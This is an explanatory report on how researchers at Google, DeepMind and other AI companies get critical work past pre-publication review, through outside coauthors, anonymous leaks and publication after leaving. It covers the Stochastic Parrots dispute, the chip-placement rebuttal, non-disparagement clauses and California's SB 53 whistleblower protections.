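# How AI company researchers publish critical work outside their employer's channels: blogs, forums, outside coauthors and essays after leaving

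## How AI companies review research before release, and the routes around that review

Much of the research on artificial intelligence comes from the companies that sell it, among them Google, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude). Their researchers send papers to the same conferences as university researchers and build careers on them, but unlike university researchers, they usually need their employer's permission first. In this internal process, called pre-publication review, the company approves, changes or refuses a paper.

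Company review differs from peer review, in which independent specialists assess whether a paper is sound before a journal or conference accepts it. Company reviewers may assess that too, but they also consider how a competitor, a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer could use the paper. This causes little trouble for most papers, and problems arise mainly with those that criticise the employer's own products or claims. Some researchers whose critical work was refused, delayed or softened have published it by other routes, such as through a coauthor at a university, on a personal website or after resigning.

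Outsiders often cannot rediscover what a company withholds, because only the company has the training data, usage records and unreleased models. In an open letter in June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about the limits of their systems, the adequacy of their safeguards and the level of risk (Robson, 2024, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff warn AI may lead to human extinction*).

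### From draft to publication

Companies seldom describe their procedures in full, and the details differ, but the usual process begins when a researcher submits a finished draft internally, often through a manager. Reviewers check it for trade secrets and legal risk, such as personal data in the examples or a sentence that a court might later read as an admission. Management then approves the paper, asks for changes or refuses it. The author must wait for approval before sending it to a conference or journal, or posting it on a preprint server, a public archive that takes papers before peer review.

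Preprint servers do little checking, so the company's reviewers may be the only people who could have stopped a paper that appears only there. Readers see only the final text, not the earlier draft or the reviewers' comments that changed it.

### Google's "sensitive topics" review, 2020

Google's process is the best documented, because journalists saw internal pages and correspondence and could compare a draft with the published version. Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020) described a new round of review, in addition to the standard check for trade secrets, that three employees said began in June of that year. Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before studying certain subjects. These included face analysis and any sorting of people by race, gender or political affiliation, along with dozens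 of others such as the oil industry, China, Israel, COVID-19, self-driving vehicles, systems that recommend content, and bias in Google's own services. Google explained on an internal page that projects that looked inoffensive were increasingly raising ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

The timing of a review matters as much as the list. A review of a finished paper leaves a draft that somebody may later show to a reporter, while a consultation before the project begins may leave no record if the researcher takes the hint and studies something else.

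Reuters found that Google had asked researchers on three papers to avoid casting its technology in a negative light. One paper was about recommender systems, which pick what a user sees next on services such as YouTube. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. The authors then removed every reference to Google products. The draft had raised concerns that recommender systems can promote disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarization, whereas the published version said they can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. It also did not credit Google researchers, for reasons Reuters could not determine.

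A paper on understanding foreign languages lost less in review. According to one source, it softened a passage about mistakes by Google Translate at the reviewers' request. The published text says in one sentence that the researchers used Google Translate and in another that they had to review and fix inaccurate translations, so a careful reader can still infer that Google Translate made the errors.

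In the remaining case, the researchers had shown that a language model can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from the web pages it was trained on, including a page of a *Harry Potter* novel. A draft explained how such leaks could infringe copyright or break European privacy law. Researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails. The researchers removed the legal discussion, and Google published the rest.

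All three papers were still released, and the last kept its central finding. They lost product names and the discussion of what the technical results could lead to, which is the part a regulator or customer would most want to read. Google managers declined to approve other papers at all, including one on the dangers of language models and a rebuttal of the company's chip design research.

Four staff researchers told Reuters they believed Google was starting to interfere with crucial studies of potential harms. One of them, senior scientist Margaret Mitchell, said that refusing papers on grounds inconsistent with good peer review would create "a serious problem of censorship." Google declined to comment. Jeff Dean, a senior vice president, had said that month that the company was improving its review because too many checks can become cumbersome. He also said its researchers had published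 more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year.

### Google DeepMind's embargo, 2025

The 2020 policy was mostly about reputation and legal exposure. Competition became a major concern after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. ChatGPT ran on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers had published in 2017 for anyone to use. In 2023 Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and the London-based DeepMind, and the Washington Post reported that the company would now publish papers only after it had had a chance to build their findings into products.

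In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former research scientists, that the merged Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the main points. The laboratory holds "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months before release, and researchers often have to convince several staff members that a paper deserves publication. Three former researchers said the laboratory was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit and results that showed Google's Gemini model comparing poorly with others.

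The report describes two blocked papers, which Berkowitz recounts in *Shifting Tides*. One criticized Gemini's capabilities compared with those of OpenAI's GPT-4. The other revealed vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, and the laboratory allegedly blocked it to avoid appearing combative. Blocking both suggests that the laboratory wanted to keep its researchers out of public disputes over products, whichever company would have benefited. If it had cared only about looking better than its rival, it would have blocked only the first.

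Google DeepMind replied that researchers learn early on from the rules what they will be able to publish, which saves wasted effort, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. It also said that it follows responsible disclosure for security flaws, which means giving the affected company time to fix a flaw before the public hears of it. The number of papers does not answer the complaint, because a laboratory could publish hundreds a year and still refuse every one that compared its main product unfavourably with a competitor's.

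Some of the outside criticism was about losing access to inventions. In The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs a Norwegian AI startup, feared that DeepMind would no longer release work like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures. Other laboratories would bear most of that loss. Holding back an unflattering test instead harms the people who use the product, and a six-month delay is long for them because the company may have replaced the model by the time the test appears.

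One researcher told the Financial Times that a ban on publishing is "a career killer", a remark that ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* repeats. The rules were a direct reason for some researchers to leave. The evidence is weaker than for 2020 because it relies on the memories of unnamed scientists, and no draft of either blocked paper has been made public.

### The London contracts, 2026

In November 2026 the Washington Post reported a further complaint from Google DeepMind's London staff, this one about their contracts rather than papers. The staff object to a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company, which in their case lasts for life. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes one employee from the Post's report, who argued that the public deserves to know about harms and often learns of them only when someone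 speaks out.

The clause became public when Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at the laboratory, resigned in October over Google's contracts with the Israeli government and the US military and spoke publicly despite it. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that Liguori first tried to raise the matter internally. A senior manager turned down her request to discuss it in a team meeting, and the company deleted links she had shared if they contained the word "genocide", citing a policy on aggressive language. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), other British employees then reread their contracts and found similar wording, and dozens joined an internal discussion about it.

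Google partly met these demands. An executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving, and a spokesperson said that Google had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and responsibility. New contracts no longer extend the ban beyond the end of employment, but the old ones still stand, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. The episode therefore brought to light an old restriction that Google has since loosened, not a new one. The staff still want the wording removed. A promise not to enforce a clause is easier to withdraw than an amended contract, and cautious people may stay silent while the clause remains. It is not known how many employees it covers.

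### The companies' reasons, and who can check them

Competition is the hardest reason for outsiders to check, because they would have to read a passage to judge whether it gives away a trade secret. The same problem has arisen with outside evaluators, independent organisations that a company allows to test its models. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both said that such evaluators should publish without editorial interference. Yet according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), the two companies were seeking significant control over what evaluators could release, for fear of exposing trade secrets. A person familiar with past dealings said that information the companies treat as crucial property can overlap with information that bears on a model's risk. Withholding it can therefore make a report less informative even if the company's fear is sincere.

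Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies disputed parts of this picture. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports from firms that are new to it. OpenAI said that it does not want to approve whole reports, and that evaluators may say when it has made large cuts. Such a notice is valuable because it warns readers that something is missing, and the 2020 recommender paper had none.

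Security reasons for delaying a paper are easier to check, though only afterwards. If a company delays a paper so that someone can fix a flaw, the reason no longer applies once the flaw is fixed, and anyone who knows of the paper can ask why it has still not appeared. But outsiders rarely know of such a paper. The public learned of the blocked ChatGPT paper from the Financial Times and its unnamed sources.

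Objections to a paper's quality are the easiest for outsiders to check, provided the draft gets out. Dean defended Google's handling of the paper on language models by saying that the paper dwelled on potential harms without discussing efforts to address them, and any specialist with the text can judge that criticism. When the draft stays private, quality is a very convenient reason to refuse publication, since every paper has faults. Legal risk is also a real concern, because a company helps potential plaintiffs when its own scientists write that its product may infringe copyright. But cutting such a passage protects the company and gives the reader nothing in return.

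### What still binds a researcher after leaving

Once researchers resign, the company can no longer review their papers, but their contractual or legal duty to keep company information confidential usually continues. Former employees can generally say what they think, but they cannot safely publish the internal data, code or messages that led them to think it, so they tend to rely more on argument and less on evidence.

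Trade secret law applies even when a researcher's contract doesn't cover disclosure. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue over the wrongful disclosure of information that has economic value because others do not know it, if the company has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The act grants immunity to a person who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but not to a person who posts it on a website.

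Non-disparagement terms go further, since they can forbid opinion as well as disclosure. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused stood to lose their vested equity, the stake they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision. Within days the company told former employees that it was releasing them from the promise, except where the obligation was mutual. Their confidentiality obligations remained. The signatories of the following month's open letter asked AI companies to let former employees raise concerns about risk in public.

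Google DeepMind has also used noncompete clauses in Britain, which keep a departing employee from joining a rival for a time. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* reports that Google told Business Insider it uses them selectively and in line with market standards. California does not enforce such clauses. Noncompetes make leaving harder for a researcher who wants to continue the same work elsewhere, though they do not bar anyone from speaking.

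SB 53, a 2025 California law aimed at AI companies, protects whistleblowers' reports but not publication. Under the California Labor Code's § 1107.1 (2025), a developer of the most powerful models may not use a contract or policy to stop a covered employee from disclosing certain dangers, or retaliate against one who does. The permitted recipients are the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. They do not include journalists, conferences or the public.

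It also covers only information that points to a violation of the law or to a catastrophic risk, which § 1107 of the California Labor Code (2025) defines as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than a billion dollars in damage. A study of mistakes in a translation product would not qualify. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee may report a violation of the statute, but that only "covered employees", those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. It is unclear exactly who belongs to that group. The statute also applies only to employment contracts under California law, which presumably leaves out most of the London staff. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed, according to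 a committee analysis for the California Assembly.

Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* describes an anonymous channel that covered employees can use to report dangers inside the company. The person who reported gets monthly updates, and the company's officers and directors get quarterly reports. This may get a danger fixed, but it will not let other scientists examine the evidence. British law protects some disclosures in the public interest, including after a job has ended, but Radar Digital points out that it does not cover all public criticism.

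### The routes, and five questions to ask of them

With review on one side and these obligations on the other, researchers have found a handful of ways to reach the public:

- An outside coauthor, employed elsewhere and not bound by the company's review, can publish a joint paper even if the company's own staff have to take their names off it.
- An anonymous document carries no name. A pseudonymous one carries an invented name, which can build a reputation over time.
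- The Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two linked discussion sites, host much research on how to make AI systems do what people intend. Authors post there without formal peer review, sometimes with their employer's full agreement.
- A personal website needs no editor's consent, though the author's contract still applies to it.
- Some researchers have shared findings privately with outside experts, who can comment on them or carry them further.
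- Post-departure publication ranges from full research papers to essays that explain a resignation.

A dataset in a journal and a paragraph of recollection on a blog are both public, but they do not deserve the same trust. Readers can use five questions to judge how much to trust each.

1. What evidence came out? Data, code or a full draft allow replication, in which the same or other people repeat a study to see whether its result holds. An account of what the author saw at work does not.
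2. Who checked it? It may have been peer reviewers, commenters on a forum, a journalist with documents in hand, or nobody.
3. Who put a name to it? Readers can question a named author and weigh that person's record and motives. The author, for that very reason, has more to lose.
4. How long did it take? A warning about a product does most good while people are still using the product.
5. Who read it? A paper may reach specialists and no one else, while a resignation may reach millions who never see the research behind it.

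## A coauthor outside Google: the Stochastic Parrots paper

A dispute over the survey paper "Stochastic Parrots" in late 2020 led within three months to the departure of both leaders of Google's Ethical AI team. "Stochastic Parrots" still came out in March 2021 because two of its seven authors worked at a university and Google had no authority over them.

### From a Twitter message to a conference

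The project began when Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who led the Google team with Margaret Mitchell, sent a private message on Twitter to Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington. Gebru had noticed a race to build ever larger language models, which learn to predict missing or upcoming words in a text, and asked whether anyone had written about the downsides. In Weights & Biases' *Emily M. Bender — Language Models and Linguistics*, Bender recalls replying that she knew of no such paper but could immediately list five or six worries. About a day later, she said the list looked like a paper outline.

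Mitchell and three other Google researchers joined, as did Angelina McMillan-Major of the University of Washington. Bender (2022) says in a talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, that the group finished in time for the 7 October deadline of FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They wrote a survey and position paper, which argued from published research and included no new data or experiments.

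Bender says the paper cleared Google's internal approval system before submission. Gebru had also told the company's public relations and policy staff about the project before the writing started, the kind of early consultation requested under Google's "sensitive topics" review. Nobody seems to have expected a dispute. Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* quotes a press account in which Mitchell thought the paper would seem boring, and an academic who read the submission called it "middle of the road." Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, knew about the paper by October.

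### What the paper argues

The published version of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) asks whether language models can be too big. It first discusses the energy and money needed to train them. An average person accounts for about 5 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, while a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and others estimated that training one model emitted 284 tonnes. The same study estimated that improving a translation model by 0.1 points on a standard quality score cost about $150,000 in computing. Such prices shut out researchers without rich backers. The climate damage also falls on people who gain little from the technology, such as residents of the Maldives, since nobody was building comparable models for their language.

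"Stochastic Parrots" next shows how each step in collecting training data makes it less diverse, though developers assume that a huge sample of web text must be diverse. To train GPT-2, for example, OpenAI followed links from Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Developers then filter the text. One widely used dataset excludes any page containing a word from a list of about 400, most of them related to sex, which removes pornography but also much that LGBTQ people write about themselves. The result is often too large for anyone to examine afterwards. "Stochastic Parrots" calls this "documentation debt" and proposes that developers collect only as much text as they can afford to document.

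The paper's title comes from its argument about whether language models understand language. Language pairs form with meaning, but a model trained only on text is given just the form. Earlier researchers had found that models passed some comprehension tests by exploiting accidental cues in the questions. People overlook this lack of understanding because they automatically imagine a writer with intentions behind any fluent text. Bender and colleagues describe a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words according to probability, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot" (stochastic means governed by chance).

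"Stochastic Parrots" predicted harm when people mistook a language model's text for the words of someone accountable. Extremists could fill recruitment forums with invented supporters, and readers would not notice mistranslations that were fluent. In one case it cites, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his "good morning" on Facebook as "attack them". The paper recommended smaller, carefully chosen datasets, exercises in which developers imagine a project's failure before starting it, and research that does not depend on ever larger models.

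### The demand to withdraw

In late November, by Bender's account, Google told Gebru either to retract the paper or to remove the Google authors' names. Gebru described this in an email to an internal mailing list, which Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed in full with Dean's message to staff. Her manager's manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her that "it has been decided" that she must retract the paper by 27 November, a date unrelated to the conference's schedule. She asked who objected, to what, and whether the authors could revise the paper. Eventually she learned that her manager could read her a "privileged and confidential document" but that she could not know who had contributed to it. She wrote a detailed response to the objections she could identify and, she says, the only answer was another order to retract.

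Dean gave staff a different account. He said the authors had shared the paper one day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and had not waited for the reviewers' feedback. By his account, a team from several departments then reviewed it and found that it "didn't meet our bar for publication", and the authors were told why.

The accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Dean's message acknowledges that the paper was approved before submission, so the dispute is partly about whether a hasty approval should have stood. The short notice cannot explain when Google objected, because Google could have raised it in October. Journals also hide their reviewers' names, so Google's refusal to identify its reviewers was not so strange. But journals let authors read the criticism and revise, and by Gebru's account Google allowed neither.

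### Whether Gebru resigned

Gebru answered the demand in an email that remains unpublished. According to Vice, she offered to remove her name from the paper if Google met certain conditions, including openness about the internal review, and proposed that they otherwise negotiate a date for her to leave. Dean similarly wrote that she wanted the name of everyone he and another manager had consulted, along with their exact feedback, and would otherwise "work on an end date".

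According to Data Center Dynamics, Google replied that it could not meet the conditions and accepted Gebru's resignation immediately. It also cut off her access to company systems. On 2 December she announced that Google had fired her. Dean told staff that the company respected her decision to resign.

Gebru said she would leave at a later date, and only if Google refused her terms, but Google ended her employment at once, so neither "resigned" nor "fired" quite fits. Vice reported that her manager, Samy Bengio, was unaware of any resignation.

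By then the conflict was about more than the paper. In the mailing-list email, Gebru had told colleagues to stop writing diversity documents, because they made no difference, and to consider what outside pressure might achieve. Google reportedly found this email "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager", and Dean criticised it in his message to staff. Fortune (2020) notes that both sides agree her exit followed the request to withdraw the paper, but that doesn't mean she would have lost her job over the paper alone.

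Dean later apologized for how he had handled Gebru's exit, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Google also announced that it would grade executives on workforce diversity goals and hire more human resources staff. Mitchell had begun documenting what had happened to Gebru. Taylor writes in *Stochastic Parrots* that Google suspended Mitchell, allegedly for running scripts that searched emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Google fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021.

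### What the outside coauthors could do

The paper stayed in peer review despite all this, because Bender and McMillan-Major did not need Google's permission. The conference's main reviewers had finished before the story reached the press, so they judged the paper without knowing who had written it. The conference accepted it on 22 December, and the final text was due a month later.

Bender could also speak publicly when her coauthors could not safely do so. She gave the draft to a reporter at MIT Technology Review, which described its contents in *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* two days after Gebru's announcement. She asked the magazine not to publish the draft, because it was an early version, and not to name the remaining Google authors, for fear of repercussions. Someone later leaked the Google-approved version on Reddit anyway. Bender had tenure, which makes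 a professor very hard to dismiss, and she told the magazine that the episode underlined the value of academic freedom.

This route suited the paper because it was a survey, so Bender could check and defend every claim from published sources. If the argument had depended on Google's usage records or unreleased models, the company could have withheld that evidence as well as its employees' names, leaving two university linguists with little to publish. For papers that need Google's approval, Bender suggested in Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* that the company limit its review to a narrow purpose, such as protecting intellectual property, and make the procedure transparent.

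### The missing names

The published paper lists four authors. It gives Gebru's affiliation as Black in AI, a group she had cofounded. The fourth author is "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", a joking pseudonym for Mitchell that anyone who had followed the news would recognize. The acknowledgements state that the paper is the work of seven authors but that "some were required by their employer to remove their names". They do not name the employer.

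The other three were Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. Their names appear in the paper in a long list of people thanked for comments and discussion, so a reader would assume they had only given feedback. Bender credited all three as coauthors in a 2022 talk, but the formal citation still omits them, so they get no credit when other researchers cite the paper.

Readers also lost information, because the byline shows no link to Google even though five of the seven authors worked there when they wrote about BERT, a language model the company uses in its search engine. Someone who had missed the news would take the paper for criticism from outside. Academics often cite themselves, and readers can normally see when they do, but this paper discusses research by its hidden authors as if strangers had done it. It reports, for instance, that Hutchinson and others found BERT associating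 phrases about disability with negative words, and it draws on a study of older bloggers that Díaz had coauthored.

"Stochastic Parrots" was published with its criticism of large language models, including BERT, whereas the recommender-systems paper had lost every mention of Google's products in review. Having an outside coauthor protected the work but not the Google employees, whose names were taken off the paper or who lost their jobs. Bender worried about "a chilling effect" on others who might attempt something similar.

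### How the dispute changed the paper's readership

Bender has said the paper got so much attention because Google connected it to firing Gebru, and that people who read it tend to wonder why anyone would be fired over it. Tech Brew reported that searches for "large language models" went from zero to 100 the week after Gebru's announcement. Those figures appear to be from a search-trends tool's relative scale, where 100 is the peak, so they show a sudden rise but not how many people searched.

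Press coverage from the first months supports Bender's view. She collects press stories about the paper on a page titled *Stochastic Parrots*, where four of the first five headlines concern Google or Gebru's exit. MIT Technology Review said it was summarising only the risks because the conflict seemed to be over them, so it left out most of the paper's suggestions for doing the research differently. In her 2022 talk, Bender said her audience had probably learned of the paper from the news before reading it, which is not how people usually find research. She wanted them to see what she and her coauthors had been trying to do as scholars.

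The dispute explains less of the later interest. *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an interview with Bender in an education journal, puts the paper's citations at more than 8,000. Many of these must date from after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when millions of people began using the kind of system the paper describes. Headlines from 2023 listed on Bender's page present the paper as an early warning, and the American Dialect Society chose "stochastic parrot" as its AI-related word of that year. Even Google's researchers were citing the paper by April 2022, according to a Bloomberg headline on the same page. Without the firing, the paper would probably have gained readers more slowly, and fewer of them would have read it to find out what had alarmed Google.

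The peer reviewers accepted the paper, and theirs is the only judgement that the publicity could not have influenced. Their acceptance is evidence against the idea that the paper was too poor to release, though conference reviewers do sometimes accept weak papers.

### Dean's objections to the content

Dean said that the paper discussed the environmental impact of large models but disregarded later research showing much greater efficiency, and that it raised concerns about bias without considering recent work on reducing it.

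MIT Technology Review read the draft, counted 128 references, and found mentions of research on making models smaller and cheaper and on measuring their biases. The draft argued that these efforts were not enough. Bender said she was very open to adding references, and the published list has 158. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Gebru's team also complained that Google applied its review policy "unevenly", according to *Google CEO Sundar Pichai apology Timnit Gebru exit* (2020).

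These replies do not fully answer Dean's criticisms. The paper's most striking figure, 284 tonnes, comes from neural architecture search, an automated procedure that tries many model designs, and does not represent an ordinary training run. Strubell's estimate for training BERT once was about 650 kilograms, less than a four-hundredth as much. The published paper mentions the search procedure and compares training a basic BERT model to a flight across America, but a careless reader will remember the larger number. Measuring bias is also different from reducing it, and the published paper still covers finding bias in much more detail than techniques for removing it from a trained model.

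But both faults were easy to correct. The authors had until January to add a paragraph on efficiency and another on reducing bias, and a reviewer who cared mainly about quality would have asked for those additions. A post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science argued that critics tend to notice omissions that conflict with their own values, so a company that blocks papers over missing literature can easily make biased decisions. Some commenters replied that every employer controls what its staff publish and owes nobody an explanation. Employers may have that right, but this gives outsiders no reason to believe that quality was the real objection.

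Others complained that the paper was one-sided. Bender answered in Tech Brew that most research in the field already dwelt on the benefits, and that she and her coauthors wanted to collect the risks in one place. She added that nobody can weigh risks against benefits for language models in general, because the balance depends on what people use them for. This is a reasonable defence of a survey of risks, but a weaker defence of the paper's recommendation that the field look beyond larger models, which requires some view of what society would give up. "Stochastic Parrots" did address one such benefit, automatic captions for deaf people, and argued that larger models might not be the only way to improve them.

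### The claims about language models in 2025 and 2026

The paper's warnings about how people would respond to language models have held up better than its description of the models themselves. In the 2025 interview, Bender recalled that she and her coauthors had felt on "thin ice" with the section about synthetic text, because in 2020 most developers used language models within larger systems, such as speech recognition, and seldom to write text for people to read. Within a few years, chatbots had become a common source of information, and mistaking fluency for understanding, as the paper had described, was an everyday problem.

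But the models also became far more capable. A July 2025 copy of the Wikipedia article *Stochastic parrot* cites benchmark studies and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton against the metaphor, on the grounds that modern models can reason and solve problems. "Haphazardly" stitching words together doesn't describe such systems well. The paper's doubts about the research direction have also held up poorly. "Stochastic Parrots" asked whether effort spent on ever larger models was leading the field "down the garden path", and that effort produced much of the progress since.

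Bender has not changed her position. She points out that "stochastic" already implies output that differs from the training text, so a model can write something new without refuting the phrase. In her view, a model trained on sequences of letters still has only the form of language. Test scores cannot settle that dispute, because Bender's idea of meaning involves what a speaker intends to convey, and performance tests do not measure intent. For the same reason, her argument is of little help in predicting which tasks a model can do.

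Sympathetic readers now accept some of the paper's claims and question others. In *🎯🦜*, Salvaggio (2026) went through the key passage line by line. He agrees that a model has no intention to communicate, but has more trouble with the claim that its text reflects no model of the reader's state of mind, since companies now use human ratings to adjust answers to an imagined reader. *Stochastic Parrots* also states that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Salvaggio sees an easy rebuttal, because much of the web consists of people sharing their thoughts, but he replies that the text preserves only the form of their sharing and not the intent. In Cybernetic Forests' *on flocks*, also from 2026, he moved away from the parrot comparison for agentic systems, which carry out tasks in many steps instead of just answering a prompt.

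The environmental argument has shifted from training models to running them, which the paper said might have a much greater environmental impact in the long run. Gebru was still making the argument in November 2026 in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), an interview about the environmental toll of AI data centres, which she says aren't really necessary.

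## A rejected rebuttal posted anonymously: Google's chip design dispute

In February 2022 Google rejected another critical paper with outside coauthors, and the next month somebody posted a draft online without the authors' names. "Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement" disputed a prominent *Nature* article about an AI system that helps design computer chips. Unlike "Stochastic Parrots", it reported experiments on Google's own software. Researchers at the University of California San Diego have since tested the same system publicly, so readers can compare the leaked internal study with an outside replication.

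### Where to put a chip's blocks

A section of a modern chip may contain a few hundred large blocks, most of them memory, and up to a few million small logic gates. Engineers must decide where each block goes before wiring everything together. Short wires make a chip faster and help it use less power. But packing the parts tightly leaves too little room for the gates and forces too many wires through the same narrow areas. There are too many possible arrangements to try them all.

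Nobody knows exactly how good a layout is until software has placed every gate and routed every wire. Programs that compare thousands of layouts therefore use a quick estimate. With the weights that Google's engineers recommended to the San Diego researchers, the estimate is:

cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

A lower cost is better. The program divides the chip's area into a grid. The San Diego team of Cheng, Kahng and colleagues explains in its slides that density depends on how full the fullest 10% of the grid squares are, and congestion on the demand for wiring in the most crowded 5%. Google's reference result for Ariane, an open-source processor with 133 large blocks, scored 0.098 for wirelength, 0.511 for density and 0.868 for congestion. With density and congestion halved, its cost is 0.098 + 0.256 + 0.434, or about 0.79.

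### How Google's system learned

In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Their method first groups the small gates into clusters, so that there are fewer things to place. A neural network then places the large blocks on the grid one at a time, based on where the earlier blocks are. After the last block, a conventional program positions the clusters and calculates the cost. The reward is the negative of the cost, so a cost of 0.79 gives a reward of −0.79. Training makes the choices that led to higher rewards more likely, and the network starts again on an empty chip.

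Google also pre-trained the network, giving it practice on 20 sections of the company's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). According to Groeneveld, who diagrammed the process for a chip design conference in 2022, the network had also learned from 10,000 labelled layouts. Google wanted the system to get better and faster with experience, so that it would need only a little more training on each new design.

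According to the *Nature* article, the system could produce in under six hours layouts that matched or beat human engineers' layouts in power consumption, performance and area. The main results covered five TPU sections, whose designs are secret. AIwire (2023) pointed out that the six hours did not include 48 hours of training on 200 ordinary processors and 20 graphics processors (GPUs). Leaving out the training time is reasonable if a company reuses the trained network for many chips, but not if it has to train a new one each time.

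### Doubts inside Google

Most public knowledge of the internal dispute comes from Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager who later sued Google. His team had to judge whether the system could become a product. His *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023) gives only his side, but it is sworn and quotes internal emails at length.

In 2020 Chatterjee's team compared the system with commercial placement tools and concluded that the tools were competitive. Google was then discussing a $120 million cloud computing deal with the maker of one of those tools. Chatterjee told colleagues that presenting the system to that company as a breakthrough would be "highly misleading".

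Google's researchers drew the opposite conclusion from what appears to be the same study. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) describes a May 2020 comparison in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU sections without knowing which method had produced them. The AI system beat one commercial tool 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with ties on the rest. Chatterjee objected that the system's 13 first places came from eight different variants of it. He also wrote that Google's team had tuned the system for each section but left the commercial tools on default settings, and had counted one tool's failed runs, about a third of its total, as losses. Google says its licences forbid publishing comparisons with commercial tools, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute.

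Chatterjee's team also tried simulated annealing, an optimisation method from the 1980s, and reported in October 2020 that it reliably beat the AI system. A follow-up study in March 2021, meant to reconcile the two teams, found that the methods did about equally well on most designs, but that annealing was faster and did better on crowded ones. According to the complaint, Joe Jiang, a member of the AI system's team, reproduced these results.

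The *Nature* article, which Jiang co-wrote, appeared three months later without them. Two members of Chatterjee's team, Anand Babu and Sungmin Bae, are listed on a 2020 preprint about the system but not on the article. Chatterjee suspected that Google's researchers dropped the two because their findings were unfavourable. He also alleges that the article was published without Google's usual pre-publication review.

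### The experiments in "Stronger Baselines"

In June 2021 Chatterjee, Bae, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and a fourth Google employee began writing a rebuttal, and scientists from outside the company joined them. TILOS, the research institute that hosts the San Diego team's code, lists six authors: Bae, Yazdanbakhsh, M.-C. Kim, Chatterjee, M. Woo and Igor Markov, a former University of Michigan professor. Yazdanbakhsh had earlier taken his name off an internal report at his manager's request. After the *Nature* article came out, he asked for his name to be restored, but wrote that he feared retaliation because his manager had co-written the article.

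The rebuttal compared the AI system with two baselines, existing methods against which researchers measure a new one. One was RePlAce, an academic program from San Diego that treats the parts of a chip as electric charges. It moves all the parts at once, shortening the wires while the parts' repulsion keeps them from piling up. On public test designs in use for nearly two decades, RePlAce produced 26% better wirelength than the AI system with about 100,000 times less computation. The rebuttal attributed this to the AI system putting blocks only at the centres of coarse grid squares, which can spread small blocks needlessly far apart.

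The other baseline was simulated annealing, named after the slow cooling of metal. The program starts from any layout and repeatedly makes a random change, such as swapping two blocks or shifting or flipping one. It keeps every change that lowers the cost, and it keeps a change that raises the cost by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the run. Accepting some bad changes early on helps the program escape from a mediocre layout that no single change would improve. At a temperature of 0.005, where the San Diego version starts, the program keeps a change that adds 0.005 to the cost about 37% of the time, but by the end of the run it almost never does.

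On a proprietary Google test, six hours of annealing beat the AI system, which had pre-trained for 48 hours and then trained for another six. The pre-training used the same designs as the test, which should have helped the system.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues note in their slides that the rebuttal had its own weaknesses: its test designs were either internal to Google or old, its measures of quality were weak, and it came without open code.

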